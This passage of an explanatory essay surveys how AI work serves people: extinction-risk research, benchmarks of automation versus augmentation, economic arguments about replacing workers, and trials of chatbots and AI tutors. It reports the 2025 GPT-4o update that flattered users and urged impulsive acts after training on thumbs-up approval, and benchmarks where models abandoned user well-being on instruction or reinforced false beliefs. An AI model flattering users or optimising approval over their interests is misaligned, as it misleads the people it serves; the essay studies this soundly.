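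The case for this rule is that extinction would end every other benefit, including any cures that AI had made possible. Markets also neglect this risk, because a person who pays to reduce it receives almost none of the gain. Critch and Krueger did not rank their 29 directions or argue that preventing extinction should override everything else.

The main weakness is that researchers can hardly measure whether they are succeeding. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.9999%. With eight billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives on average, more than a drug that saves 5,000. If the project lowers the chance by only a tenth as much, it saves 800, and the drug is better. No experiment can distinguish these cases. The research could also increase the risk, since a safety method that works on today's systems but fails on stronger ones may give people false confidence.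 Critch and Krueger therefore discuss the possible side effects of each research direction they consider.

A laboratory can combine the rules. For AlphaFold, DeepMind chose a problem that scientists needed to solve, used methods it had developed for games, and held back viral proteins as a precaution. The rules conflict when following one takes staff and computers needed to follow another.

### How laboratories divide their effort

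DeepMind has recently moved towards general-purpose AI systems. 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), a Chinese report of a Financial Times story, describes how the company broke up the AlphaFold team. Over the previous year it had reassigned most of the original paper's authors, and nearly a quarter of those who worked full-time at DeepMind had left. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, said that its strategy for nine years had been to pursue grand challenges, each with one clear goal. DeepMind now concentrates on systems, built on its general language model Gemini, that can assist scientists and eventually automate parts of research.

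Commercial competition probably contributed. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, moved to a Google team that was trying to catch up with rivals in AI coding, then left for Anthropic. But the AlphaFold team had largely finished its original task. Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose earlier work helped make AlphaFold possible, told Scientific American that she would have done the same. DeepMind has kept some specialised projects, including ones on enzymes, nuclear fusion and genomics.

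Investors still fund AI aimed at particular needs. Isomorphic raised $600 million in April 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion that November. *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the two 2026 rounds were the largest in biotechnology that year. Investors expect a return, so these sums reflect what they think new drugs could earn as well as how much people need them.

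No public figures for 2025 or 2026 seem to divide all AI research among the three aims. Anyone compiling them would have to decide how to count work that serves more than one aim. A Gemini system that helps biologists study malaria, for example, meets a need and also advances general capability. Laboratories could make the count easier by recording the main reason for each large project when they approve it, then publishing how much staff time and computing power went to each.

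## Whether AI should be measured by how well it replaces people

DeepMind chose protein folding partly because the CASP competition would show clearly whether it had succeeded. Researchers like problems that come with a score, so the tests they share influence what they build. Many of these tests, called benchmarks, compare an AI system working alone with a person working alone. Critics argue that a field that aims to benefit people should measure how much AI helps them with their own work. Others reply that machines that replaced workers would benefit people most, if everyone got a share of what the machines produced.

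### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built a test from real freelance work. They collected 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers, in 23 categories including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each project consists of a brief, the files needed to do the job, and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

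An AI agent receives the brief and the files and must deliver finished work. Three evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The majority decides, and the evaluators agreed about 94% of the time. The agent's score, called its automation rate, is the percentage of projects it passes.

In October 2025, evaluators accepted the work of the best agent, Manus, on 2.5% of the projects. These were mostly cheap projects, together worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 total. Evaluators rejected the other work for reasons such as corrupt files, childish drawings and a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

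By November 2026 the best score was far higher. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists 41.3% for that model, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some of the rise since 2025 may come from better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step. Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reproduces an update in which the index's makers paired newer models with stronger scaffolding.

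A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of freelance work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, jobs that involve teamwork or dealing with a client (such as tutoring), and anything that takes a long time to evaluate.

But AI can affect freelancers well before it can do most of their projects. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a job, and having an agent try it first and checking the result costs $20 in total. If the agent fails, the client hires the freelancer. At a success rate of 2.5%, trying the agent first costs 20 + 0.975 × 200 = $215 on average, so it is cheaper to hire the freelancer straight away. At 41.3%, it costs 20 + 0.587 × 200 = $137. Trying the agent first saves money at any success rate above 10%.

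In this example the client saves about $63 a job and freelancers lose about $83, but the freelancers get back the time the work would have taken. The client and freelancers together come out ahead only if the freelancers can use that time for something worth at least $20, and an automation rate doesn't show whether they can.

### The objection that such tests reward substitution

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue that benchmarks steer research, so testing machines against people encourages developers to build replacements for people. Developers get no credit for giving a system other skills, such as asking a useful question, admitting uncertainty or helping a colleague learn. In the Remote Labor Index, for example, an agent cannot ask the client anything, so its developers cannot raise its score by improving its questions. Kulveit and colleagues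 also cite research finding that a more accurate system can make a team less effective, because people struggle to predict what it will do.

Mazeika and colleagues can fairly reply that they built the index so that governments and workers could see automation coming. People need to measure a trend even if they dislike it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that some tests of AI on its own are essential, for instance before a self-driving car goes on the road. However, the makers of an index do not control how others use it. Anthropic includes its score in a table that promotes its model, and a rival can beat that score only by automating more projects. It is unclear how much this changes research, since customers who want to cut their labour costs would pay for automation even without a benchmark.

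*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) still tested AI on its own, but based its tasks on work that people wanted to hand over. It started from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted AI to take over each of their duties. Its 130 tasks, in 35 occupations, were built from duties that scored above 3. The duty reporters most wanted to hand over was checking facts against sources, so in one task an agent has to compare several years of water-quality data and find the communities at risk. In May 2026 the best agent scored 45.9 out of 100.

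JobBench gives workers a say in what AI developers aim for, which fits the view that people benefit from getting what they want. But employers decide how to use the time saved. If AI took over fact-checking that fills 30% of reporters' hours, a newspaper with ten reporters could publish more investigations, or it could cut three reporters and publish as much as before.

### The Turing Trap

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson has made the best-known economic case against imitating people. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, named the problem after Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to test a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person. The argument has four steps:

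1. A machine that does what a worker does competes with that worker. If someone produces $30 of value an hour and a machine can do the same for $5, an employer has little reason to pay the person more than $5. A tool that raises the worker's output to $50 has the opposite effect, because employers will compete to hire someone who can use it.
2. Workers have bargaining power partly because their knowledge is in their heads. Once a company has that knowledge in software, it can own it, copy it and manage without them.
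3. Wealth brings political influence, so the owners of the machines gain more say over taxes and laws.
4. A government could still share out the gains. But people whose work nobody needed would be in a weak position if those in power later decided to stop.

The trap is the final state, in which people without power have no way to improve their position.

Brynjolfsson also explains why people keep pursuing AI that replaces people. Researchers find imitation attractive because a person's ability to do a task proves that the task is possible, while inventing a useful new task is hard. Managers can replace a worker with a machine without redesigning the business, and they can easily measure the savings. Governments add to these incentives by taxing work more heavily. In 2021 the top federal rate in the United States was 37% on income from work and 20% on long-term capital gains, and a firm without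 employees pays no payroll tax.

Brynjolfsson argues that augmentation, or helping people do more, has mattered more than automation in the past. If an inventor had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had unlimited pots and carts but no modern medicine. Most of the value since then has come from new goods and services, and 60% of people work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

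AI that helps some workers can put others out of a job. If AI doubles each translator's output and demand for translation rises by only half, an agency that had 100 translators needs 75. Demand sometimes grows faster than output per worker. Jet engines let each pilot carry many more passengers, but people flew so much more that airlines hired more pilots. Nobody can tell from the tool's design alone which will happen, and Brynjolfsson concedes that helping and replacing are hard to distinguish in practice.

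The historical evidence may also be a poor guide to AI. Workers replaced by earlier machines could move to tasks the machines couldn't do. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* points out that AI able to do every kind of work could do the new tasks too. Brynjolfsson relied partly on a study of 950 occupations that found none in which machine learning could do every task. That study predates agents that can finish two in five freelance projects.

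### Human-centred AI

Some computer scientists share Brynjolfsson's preference for augmentation and call their approach human-centred AI. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland set out an influential version in 2020. He treats automation and human control as separate scales, though designers often assume that more of one means less of the other, and he recommends aiming high on both. A digital camera, for example, can set its own focus and exposure, but the photographer chooses the picture and can override the settings. Shneiderman prefers to call AI a tool rather than a teammate, because people remain responsible for what their tools do. He also wants organisations to keep records of what their systems do and to accept independent oversight.

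Stanford University launched its Institute for Human-Centered AI in 2019 under the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy. It supports research on AI inspired by human intelligence, on the effects of AI on society, and on AI that enhances people's abilities instead of replacing them. The research on society also involves economists, lawyers and philosophers.

A tool can meet Shneiderman's standard and still lead to the outcome Brynjolfsson fears. Suppose a firm dismisses 19 of its 20 designers and gives the last one a powerful team of AI agents and full control over them. The tool would pass Shneiderman's test, which concerns the people who use a system. A laboratory that adopted the test would still have to decide how much weight to give people who lose their jobs.

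### Testing people and AI together

Chess players call a person and a computer who play as a team a centaur. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, proposed "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system do a task together. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* describes how to compare the results. The team's performance, *Y*, depends on the computing budget, *K*, and the minutes of human time, *L*:

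*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*)

The difference between *f*(*K*, *L*) and *f*(0, *L*) is how much the AI helps the person, and the difference between *f*(*K*, *L*) and *f*(*K*, 0) is how much the person adds to the AI. Testers can also report how much one more minute of human time adds. An employer could use that figure to see when a person no longer adds anything, so centaur evaluations could encourage replacement too.

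Haupt and Brynjolfsson are still preparing their own evaluations, but other researchers have run similar tests. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *CentaurEval*, gave 45 programmers four tasks each, two with an AI coding assistant and two without. They also had the assistant attempt 450 tasks alone. These were the percentages of tasks completed:

| Difficulty | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
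|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.3% | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Medium | 0.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Hard | 0.0% | 6.7% | 23.3% |
| All tasks | 0.7% | 18.9% | 31.1% |

Programmers completed 17 of 90 tasks alone and 28 of 90 with help. But Luo and colleagues kept only tasks that AI models nearly always failed, so the results cannot show how often programmers meet such tasks at work. The models date from mid-2025, and Luo and colleagues expect later ones to complete some of the tasks without people.

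A much larger body of evidence is less encouraging about teamwork. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to combine the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer to about the 70th percentile. In a smaller set of 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

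A person working with an AI system can do worse than the system alone if the person overrules good advice. Suppose the system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the person corrects 4 of its mistakes but changes 10 of its right answers to wrong ones. Together they get 84, which is better than the 75 the person would have got alone but worse than the system's 90.

Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those studies may also have differed in other ways. Their overall result gives reason to doubt that joint testing will by itself lead to AI that keeps people in work, because removing the person will improve the score on a test that measures only output whenever the AI does better alone. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore also measure what happens to the people, including whether they learn, feel in control and know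 when to trust the system. Most experiments have been too short to show whether people learn, which matters especially for students.

Joint tests can still reveal what solo tests miss. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models did seven work tasks themselves with how well they advised a weaker AI model on those tasks. The model that was best at doing the work was not the best adviser on five of the seven tasks. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no advice than with advice from any model. However, people might use the advice better than the weaker model did, or ignore it when it was bad.

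Who gains from AI help also matters. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, 667 people solved reasoning problems with and without help from older models. People of lower ability gained most, which favours augmentation for anyone who gives priority to the worse off. Even a weak model helped, and a stronger one helped only somewhat more.

Such tests are slow and expensive because they need human participants. Kulveit and colleagues suggest testing AI alone first, then with simulated people, and with real people only when a system is close to release. They admit that current simulations probably miss much of how real users behave, including tiredness and biases.

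### The case for automating everything

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, want AI to replace human labour entirely. The company's launch statement, quoted in thezvi's *You Better Mechanize*, promises work environments and benchmarks that "will enable the full automation of the economy". The founders therefore agree with Kulveit and colleagues that benchmarks influence what AI becomes, but they welcome the result and have a commercial interest in it.

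Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, accept that full automation would make wages collapse, perhaps below what a person needs to survive. They argue that most people would still be far better off, because people also receive rent, returns on investments, and government payments such as pensions. An AI workforce could grow much faster than a human one, and Barnett and colleagues call a tenfold increase in output a conservative estimate. They calculate that if tax revenue rose in proportion, the United States could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

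They compare this to the end of child labour. Families in farming societies needed their children to work, and machines made it possible to send them to school instead. Few people would now call that a loss, although the children stopped earning. The comparison shows that augmentation has drawbacks too. A laboratory that avoids replacing people leaves some of them in dull or dangerous jobs that a machine could have done, and others paying more for what those jobs produce.

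An example shows why Barnett and colleagues treat distribution as a manageable problem. Suppose 90 workers and 10 owners share an output of 100 units, with 60 going to the workers. Full automation raises output to 1,000 and cuts wages to nothing. A 6% tax on that output would give the workers back their 60 units, and a 20% tax would more than triple their original income.

The transfer is clearly affordable, so the dispute is over whether workers could secure and keep it. Barnett and colleagues point out that rich countries have increased public social spending from under 10% of national income a century ago to between 15% and 35%, even though the wealthy presumably preferred lower taxes. Brynjolfsson's argument suggests the reply that employers and governments needed workers throughout that period, and workers could strike. Nobody has observed a democracy in which most voters produce nothing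 that the owners of capital need. Brynjolfsson also recalls that economists supported free trade on the understanding that the winners would compensate the losers, but the winners largely didn't.

Barnett and colleagues are most confident about citizens of rich democracies, and they acknowledge that people elsewhere who have no capital may be at greater risk. That is a serious gap in a plan to benefit humanity, because welfare states rarely pay much to people in other countries. In Qatar, which they use as a comparison, citizens live very well on the work of migrants, who make up about 94% of the workforce, but most government benefits go only to citizens.

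Not everyone would accept money as a full replacement for work. A hedonist might welcome a life of leisure, but someone who thinks achievement or being needed is part of a good life would want to know what people would have instead of work. Full automation would also remove the option of earning a living, which would be a loss under the capability approach unless people gained an equally important option.

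### Pro-worker AI and the evidence from jobs

Barnett and colleagues call the automation of all labour inevitable. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reject this and argue that governments can influence the kinds of AI that companies develop. They favour "pro-worker" AI, which makes workers' skills more valuable or creates new tasks for them. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) gives the example of tools that help teachers adapt lessons to each pupil, and suggests tax breaks and research funding for such AI. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also want governments to stop taxing companies more heavily for employing people than for buying machines and software.

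Equal taxes would remove a reason to automate that is unrelated to whether the machine does the job better. Subsidies are harder to justify, because officials would have to predict which tools will help workers, and the same tool may help workers in one firm and replace them in another. The approach also depends on some work still requiring people. If AI soon does every task better and more cheaply, pro-worker policies will only delay workers' loss of bargaining power, and questions about who owns the machines will become more urgent.

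In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson and two colleagues used American payroll records to show that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people used AI mainly to automate tasks rather than to help them do the tasks. This fits the Turing Trap, but companies did not adopt AI at random, and the study could not completely separate AI's effects from those of other changes in these occupations. For example, some of the most exposed occupations, such as programming, had also grown unusually fast during the pandemic.

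How people use AI is another imperfect clue to whether it replaces them. Kulveit and colleagues report that Anthropic classed 52% of tasks as augmenting people, up from 47% in 2025. But a worker who uses an AI assistant to do two people's jobs would count as augmented, even if the second person had been dismissed.

Labour's share of income, the part of an economy's income that goes to workers, is even harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson noted in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, that it was declining. Trade, weaker unions and companies with little competition can lower it, as can machines. Workers can also earn more while their share falls. If an economy's income rises from 100 to 150 units while wages rise from 60 to 75, labour's share drops from 60% to 50% although workers earn 25% more. Barnett and colleagues could regard this as progress, but Brynjolfsson would still worry if it meant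 that employers needed workers less.

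## Whether people who use chatbots and AI tutors are better off

Tests of people working with AI mostly measure the work they produce together. Chatbots and AI tutors also need to benefit their users, which is harder to measure. Companies can easily count how many users like a product, but OpenAI learned in April 2025 that users can like a chatbot more even when it serves them less well.

### How user approval misled OpenAI

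On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Three days later the company began withdrawing the update because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

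OpenAI improves its models partly by reinforcement learning, scoring their answers with several reward signals for qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

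A thumbs-up is often a reasonable proxy for benefit, since people tend to press thumbs-down when something has gone wrong, but giving approval too much weight in training can favor flattery over help. Suppose a user asks about leaving a job to open a café. An honest answer, which points out that the user's savings would last only four months, scores 8 for helpfulness and 5 for approval. A flattering answer scores 5 for helpfulness and 9 for approval. If approval makes up 10% of the reward and helpfulness the rest, the honest answer earns 7.7 and the flattering one 5.4. If approval makes up half, the honest answer earns 6.5 and the flattering one 7.0. Once approval's share passes 3/7, or about 43%, training favors the flattering answer, which raises approval from 5 to 9 but lowers helpfulness from 8 to 5.

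OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. In an A/B test, the company gives a small number of users the new version and compares their responses with those of other users. The test measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on all of these, so the test had the same weakness as the training. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like it. The company later called this the wrong decision, and it now tests for sycophancy and has committed to blocking a release over such problems even when the A/B tests look good.

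In its first statement on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with the café owner, who will be less pleased with the flattering answer after four months. It helps less with users who stay satisfied with something that is bad for them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later retired GPT-4o, and that some users who had formed deep attachments to it objected. Their long-term satisfaction may have been very high, but someone would have had to look at the rest of their lives to find out whether they were better off with GPT-4o.

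### A trial of chatbots and loneliness

A month before the update, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had published a trial that did look at users' lives. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to a version of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and to a type of conversation (personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked), making nine groups.

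Fang and colleagues used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive use of it. After four weeks, participants were slightly less lonely on average, but they socialised slightly less. The trial can't show whether chatbots caused either change, because everyone in it used one. Holidays or the change of season could have had the same effects.

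The random assignment does allow comparisons between versions of the chatbot. Among people who spent the same amount of time with it, those who used either voice version ended up less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed. The difference in loneliness was at most 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, or about a twentieth of a standard deviation. People assigned personal subjects ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own subjects, but less dependent on the chatbot.

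Even these comparisons are uncertain because Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent with the chatbot. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 minutes for people who typed. If longer use makes people lonelier, the adjustment would hide the part of the voice's effect that comes from the extra minutes, and the voice could appear to help even if it does no good overall.

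Participants who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, socialised less, depended on it more and used it more compulsively. The researchers did not assign these differences in use, so they cannot tell whether heavy use caused the loneliness. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, to account for the possibility that people who were already lonely used it more. But events during the study could produce the same pattern. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more as a result.

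Researchers could settle this by randomly assigning some people to use a chatbot for five minutes a day and others for an hour. Fang and colleagues' trial provides little evidence about such heavy use, because the average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT and the heaviest user averaged less than 28.

To learn whether chatbots affect loneliness, researchers need a comparison group that does not use them. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which some participants talked to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, and the others did an activity without AI.

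### Benchmarks for well-being

Trials with people are slow, so several groups have built benchmarks that score a model's answers for their likely effect on well-being. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions covering seven parts of a good life: character, close relationships, happiness, meaning, health, financial stability, and faith. Some questions have correct answers, and AI models grade the responses to the rest, which call for judgement.

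Hilliard and colleagues combine the seven scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the seventh root. A low score reduces this mean much more than it reduces an ordinary average. A model that scored 90 on six parts and 10 on the seventh would have an ordinary average of 79 but a geometric mean of 66. The choice of formula therefore implies a view of well-being in which excellent answers about health cannot easily make up for poor ones about faith. Many objective list theorists would accept that view, but a user with no interest in religion might not.

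HumaneBench tests whether an AI model keeps protecting users when someone tells it not to. Its maker, Building Humane Technology, is a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated public purpose. Rumage (2025) reports that the company was founded in 2024. Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being* describes the test's 800 situations, which include a teenager worried about body image and a person under pressure in an unhealthy relationship. Each model responds with no special instructions, with instructions to protect well-being, and with instructions to disregard it. Three AI models grade the answers.

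All 15 models in the first round, in late 2025, behaved acceptably without special instructions. When told to disregard well-being, 10 gave harmful answers. ForkLog reports that only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept supporting users when given this instruction. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also graders, and a grader could give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, though both models may have deserved their scores. Companies have since replaced many of these models.

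Few users would tell a chatbot to ignore their well-being, so the result matters more when a company builds a companion app on another company's model and instructs the model to keep people talking.

Tests of single answers can also miss problems that build up during a conversation. Fortune reports that mpathic, a company that studies how chatbots handle sensitive subjects, tested six major models on misinformation in conversations with many turns. The most common harm was encouraging or building on a user's false belief.

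ImpactBench, an open benchmark from MIT, has the easiest grading for outsiders to check. Experts choose its criteria, and the tests are run by researchers, not the companies that make the models. According to MIT Media Lab's *Whether AI supports mental health or encourages harm?*, anyone can trace a score back to the conversations behind it.

All four benchmarks grade what a model writes, and nobody appears to have shown that people who use a high-scoring model end up better off. The loneliness trial gives some reason to doubt that they do. Fang and colleagues used AI to classify the chatbot's messages and found that, on average, 47% of the text version's messages were empathetic, compared with 29% of the neutral voice's. The text version also reminded people more often of the value of human relationships. A benchmark that graded these messages would probably have scored the text version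 higher, yet its users ended up lonelier and more dependent than people who spent as long with the neutral voice. The versions differed in other ways, and the effects were small, so this is only weak evidence that good messages fail to help. But a benchmark's makers should have to show that its scores predict something about users.

Researchers can score models by what happens to the people who use them. In *StudentBench* (2026), students take a practice test for the GRE, a graduate school admission exam. The researchers then randomly give them an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and test them again. A tutor's score is the average rise in the percentage of questions its students answer correctly. Tutors can see a student's mistakes on the first test but not the questions on the second. AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains.

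Benchmarks of whether users benefit work well for learning because a student can show a gain soon after a lesson. A benchmark for loneliness would have to follow people for months, and by then the model's developer might have replaced it.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Exams are a better measure than approval of whether a tutor helps, since a student can enjoy a lesson and learn nothing from it. Even so, three randomised trials reported in 2026 reached very different results:

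- In June, Google DeepMind announced a gain in mathematics among schoolchildren in Sierra Leone. Google and its partner Fab AI describe the trial in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026).
- In August, Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, reported small gains in Tennessee from Khan Academy, a website for practising mathematics, with its AI tutor Khanmigo.
- In October, Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reported lower grades at the University of Maryland among students whose instructors offered an AI study assistant.

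| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in 12 junior secondary schools | Pupils behind in mathematics at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Length | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| Supervision | Teachers planned and led each lesson | Staff ran daily sessions, but pupils chose when to ask the tutor | Students used the assistant if they wished |
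| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons | Ordinary remedial sessions, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the assistant |
| Actual use | 69% of students had at least 12 hours | The median pupil messaged the tutor on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever used it |
| Outcome | Mathematics test from an outside organisation | The district's usual mathematics test | Final course grade |
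| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 in sections of the same course |

The gain in Sierra Leone would move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The true effect could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, a range that is wide partly because the researchers assigned 48 whole classrooms rather than individual students. Pairs of students shared a device and worked through a lesson with Gemini, and then the teacher led a discussion. Teachers in the comparison group had the same training, so the training does not explain the difference, but working in pairs and discussing the results could account for part of it. A third group that did the same kind of lesson on paper would have shown how much Gemini added.

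Students in Sierra Leone who were already good at mathematics gained most. The estimates in *Teaching with Gemini* imply a gain of about 0.45 for a student who started one standard deviation above the average, and about 0.06 for a student who started one standard deviation below it. A funder who gives priority to the worst off should therefore value the programme less than a funder who considers only its average effect.

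In Tennessee the comparison group already had more help, because many of its pupils practised with other mathematics software. The trial therefore measured what Khan Academy and Khanmigo added to that software. Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains were about what other research would predict from Khan Academy without AI. The median pupil messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

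In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy but was not involved in the research, prefers a larger figure from the same trial, 0.14 standard deviations. That figure is an estimate for a pupil who takes part actively for a full year, while 0.06 to 0.08 is the average for everyone in the grades that got the programme. A parent whose child will certainly take part might use the larger figure, but a school district should use the smaller one because it has to pay for pupils who drop out or improve enough to leave. The programme costs about $15 a pupil each year. Intensive human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations but often costs several thousand dollars.

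The Maryland result is the hardest to explain. A fall of 0.37 standard deviations would move an average student to about the 36th percentile. If only the 15% of students who used the assistant were affected, each would have had to fall by about 0.37 / 0.15 = 2.5 standard deviations, which would put an average student below the 1st percentile. Asking a chatbot a few questions could hardly cause so large a fall, and about 40% of the users had only one session.

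Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that many of the main claims have little support. The assistant might have affected students who never opened it, for example if an official AI tool made them feel freer to use ChatGPT for coursework. The lower average could also be due to chance, because only 15 instructors offered the assistant and a few strict graders among them could have lowered it. Across all the courses in the trial, the estimated fall was 0.29, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

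The trial also provides little evidence about tutoring. Instructors could set the assistant to guide students towards an answer, but only two had it in that mode at the end of the semester. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work.

Another trial with university students had the opposite result. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (plausible range 0.06 to 0.59) on exams that students typically took by hand under supervision. Together, the two trials suggest that universities should not expect much from simply making an assistant available, and that instructors can do better by building one into a course.

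Both trials randomly assigned access. Like the findings on heavy chatbot use, studies that compare people by how much they chose to use a tool may reflect differences between those people rather than the tool's effect. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona who had access to an AI tutor called Goblins. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less, but they may also have been keener on mathematics. Heavier users had worse outcomes in the loneliness trial and better ones in Arizona, but neither comparison shows what effect the AI had.

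### Better homework and worse exams

Homework grades can mislead schools, as thumbs-up ratings misled OpenAI. For *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, David Stromberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu followed 26,811 Chinese secondary school pupils for 30 months, PPC Land reports. Pupils who used AI spent about a third less time on homework and got 18% higher marks for it, but their scores in closed-book exams fell by 20%. The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of users who finished their homework unusually fast and scored unusually well on it, which suggests they were letting AI do the work. Pupils who used AI but spent as long as others on their homework lost much less.

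These pupils chose whether to use AI, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial. But it followed them for much longer. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* reports that the full gap in entrance exam results took about two years to appear, so an eight-week trial could miss such a loss.

Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams taken without it. Students whose version gave only guidance did not do worse, so a tutor that withholds answers may avoid the problem.

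### Which results each theory would accept

People with different theories of well-being would want to measure different things:

| Theory | For a chatbot | For an AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Mood and loneliness over many months | Enjoyment of lessons, and how happy students are later |
| Satisfaction of actual desires | Approval and return visits | Whether students choose to use the tutor |
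| Satisfaction of informed desires | Whether users would keep it after seeing how it affected similar people | Whether students would keep it after seeing their exam results |
| Objective list | Friendships and true beliefs | Knowledge and understanding |
| Capability approach | Whether users still have people to turn to, and can stop using it | What students can do without AI |

Even if a later trial with a proper comparison group confirmed the loneliness trial's average changes, people would disagree about whether those changes left users better off. A hedonist could count the fall in loneliness as a benefit, while an objective list theorist who values friendship could count the fall in socialising as a harm.

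A user's approval matters directly only on the view that people are better off when they get what they actually want. On other views it is evidence of benefit, and the GPT-4o update shows that this evidence can be misleading. Even someone who holds the desire view can object to measuring benefit by thumbs-up ratings. The person with the café plan wanted praise at that moment, but probably wanted more strongly not to go bankrupt. A measure of desire satisfaction should include what people want from their lives as well as what they want from a conversation.

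The theories disagree less about tutors. Mathematics exam results matter to an objective list theorist because knowledge is good in itself, to a supporter of the capability approach because they open up courses and jobs, and to a desire theorist if the student wants to pass. A hedonist needs evidence that learning mathematics makes life more pleasant. Teachers in Sierra Leone gave some evidence of enjoyment when they reported that students rushed to lessons with Gemini. Almost everyone should prefer an exam taken without AI to a homework mark as evidence of learning, since the mark may only show what the AI can do.

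### How to test whether a product benefits people

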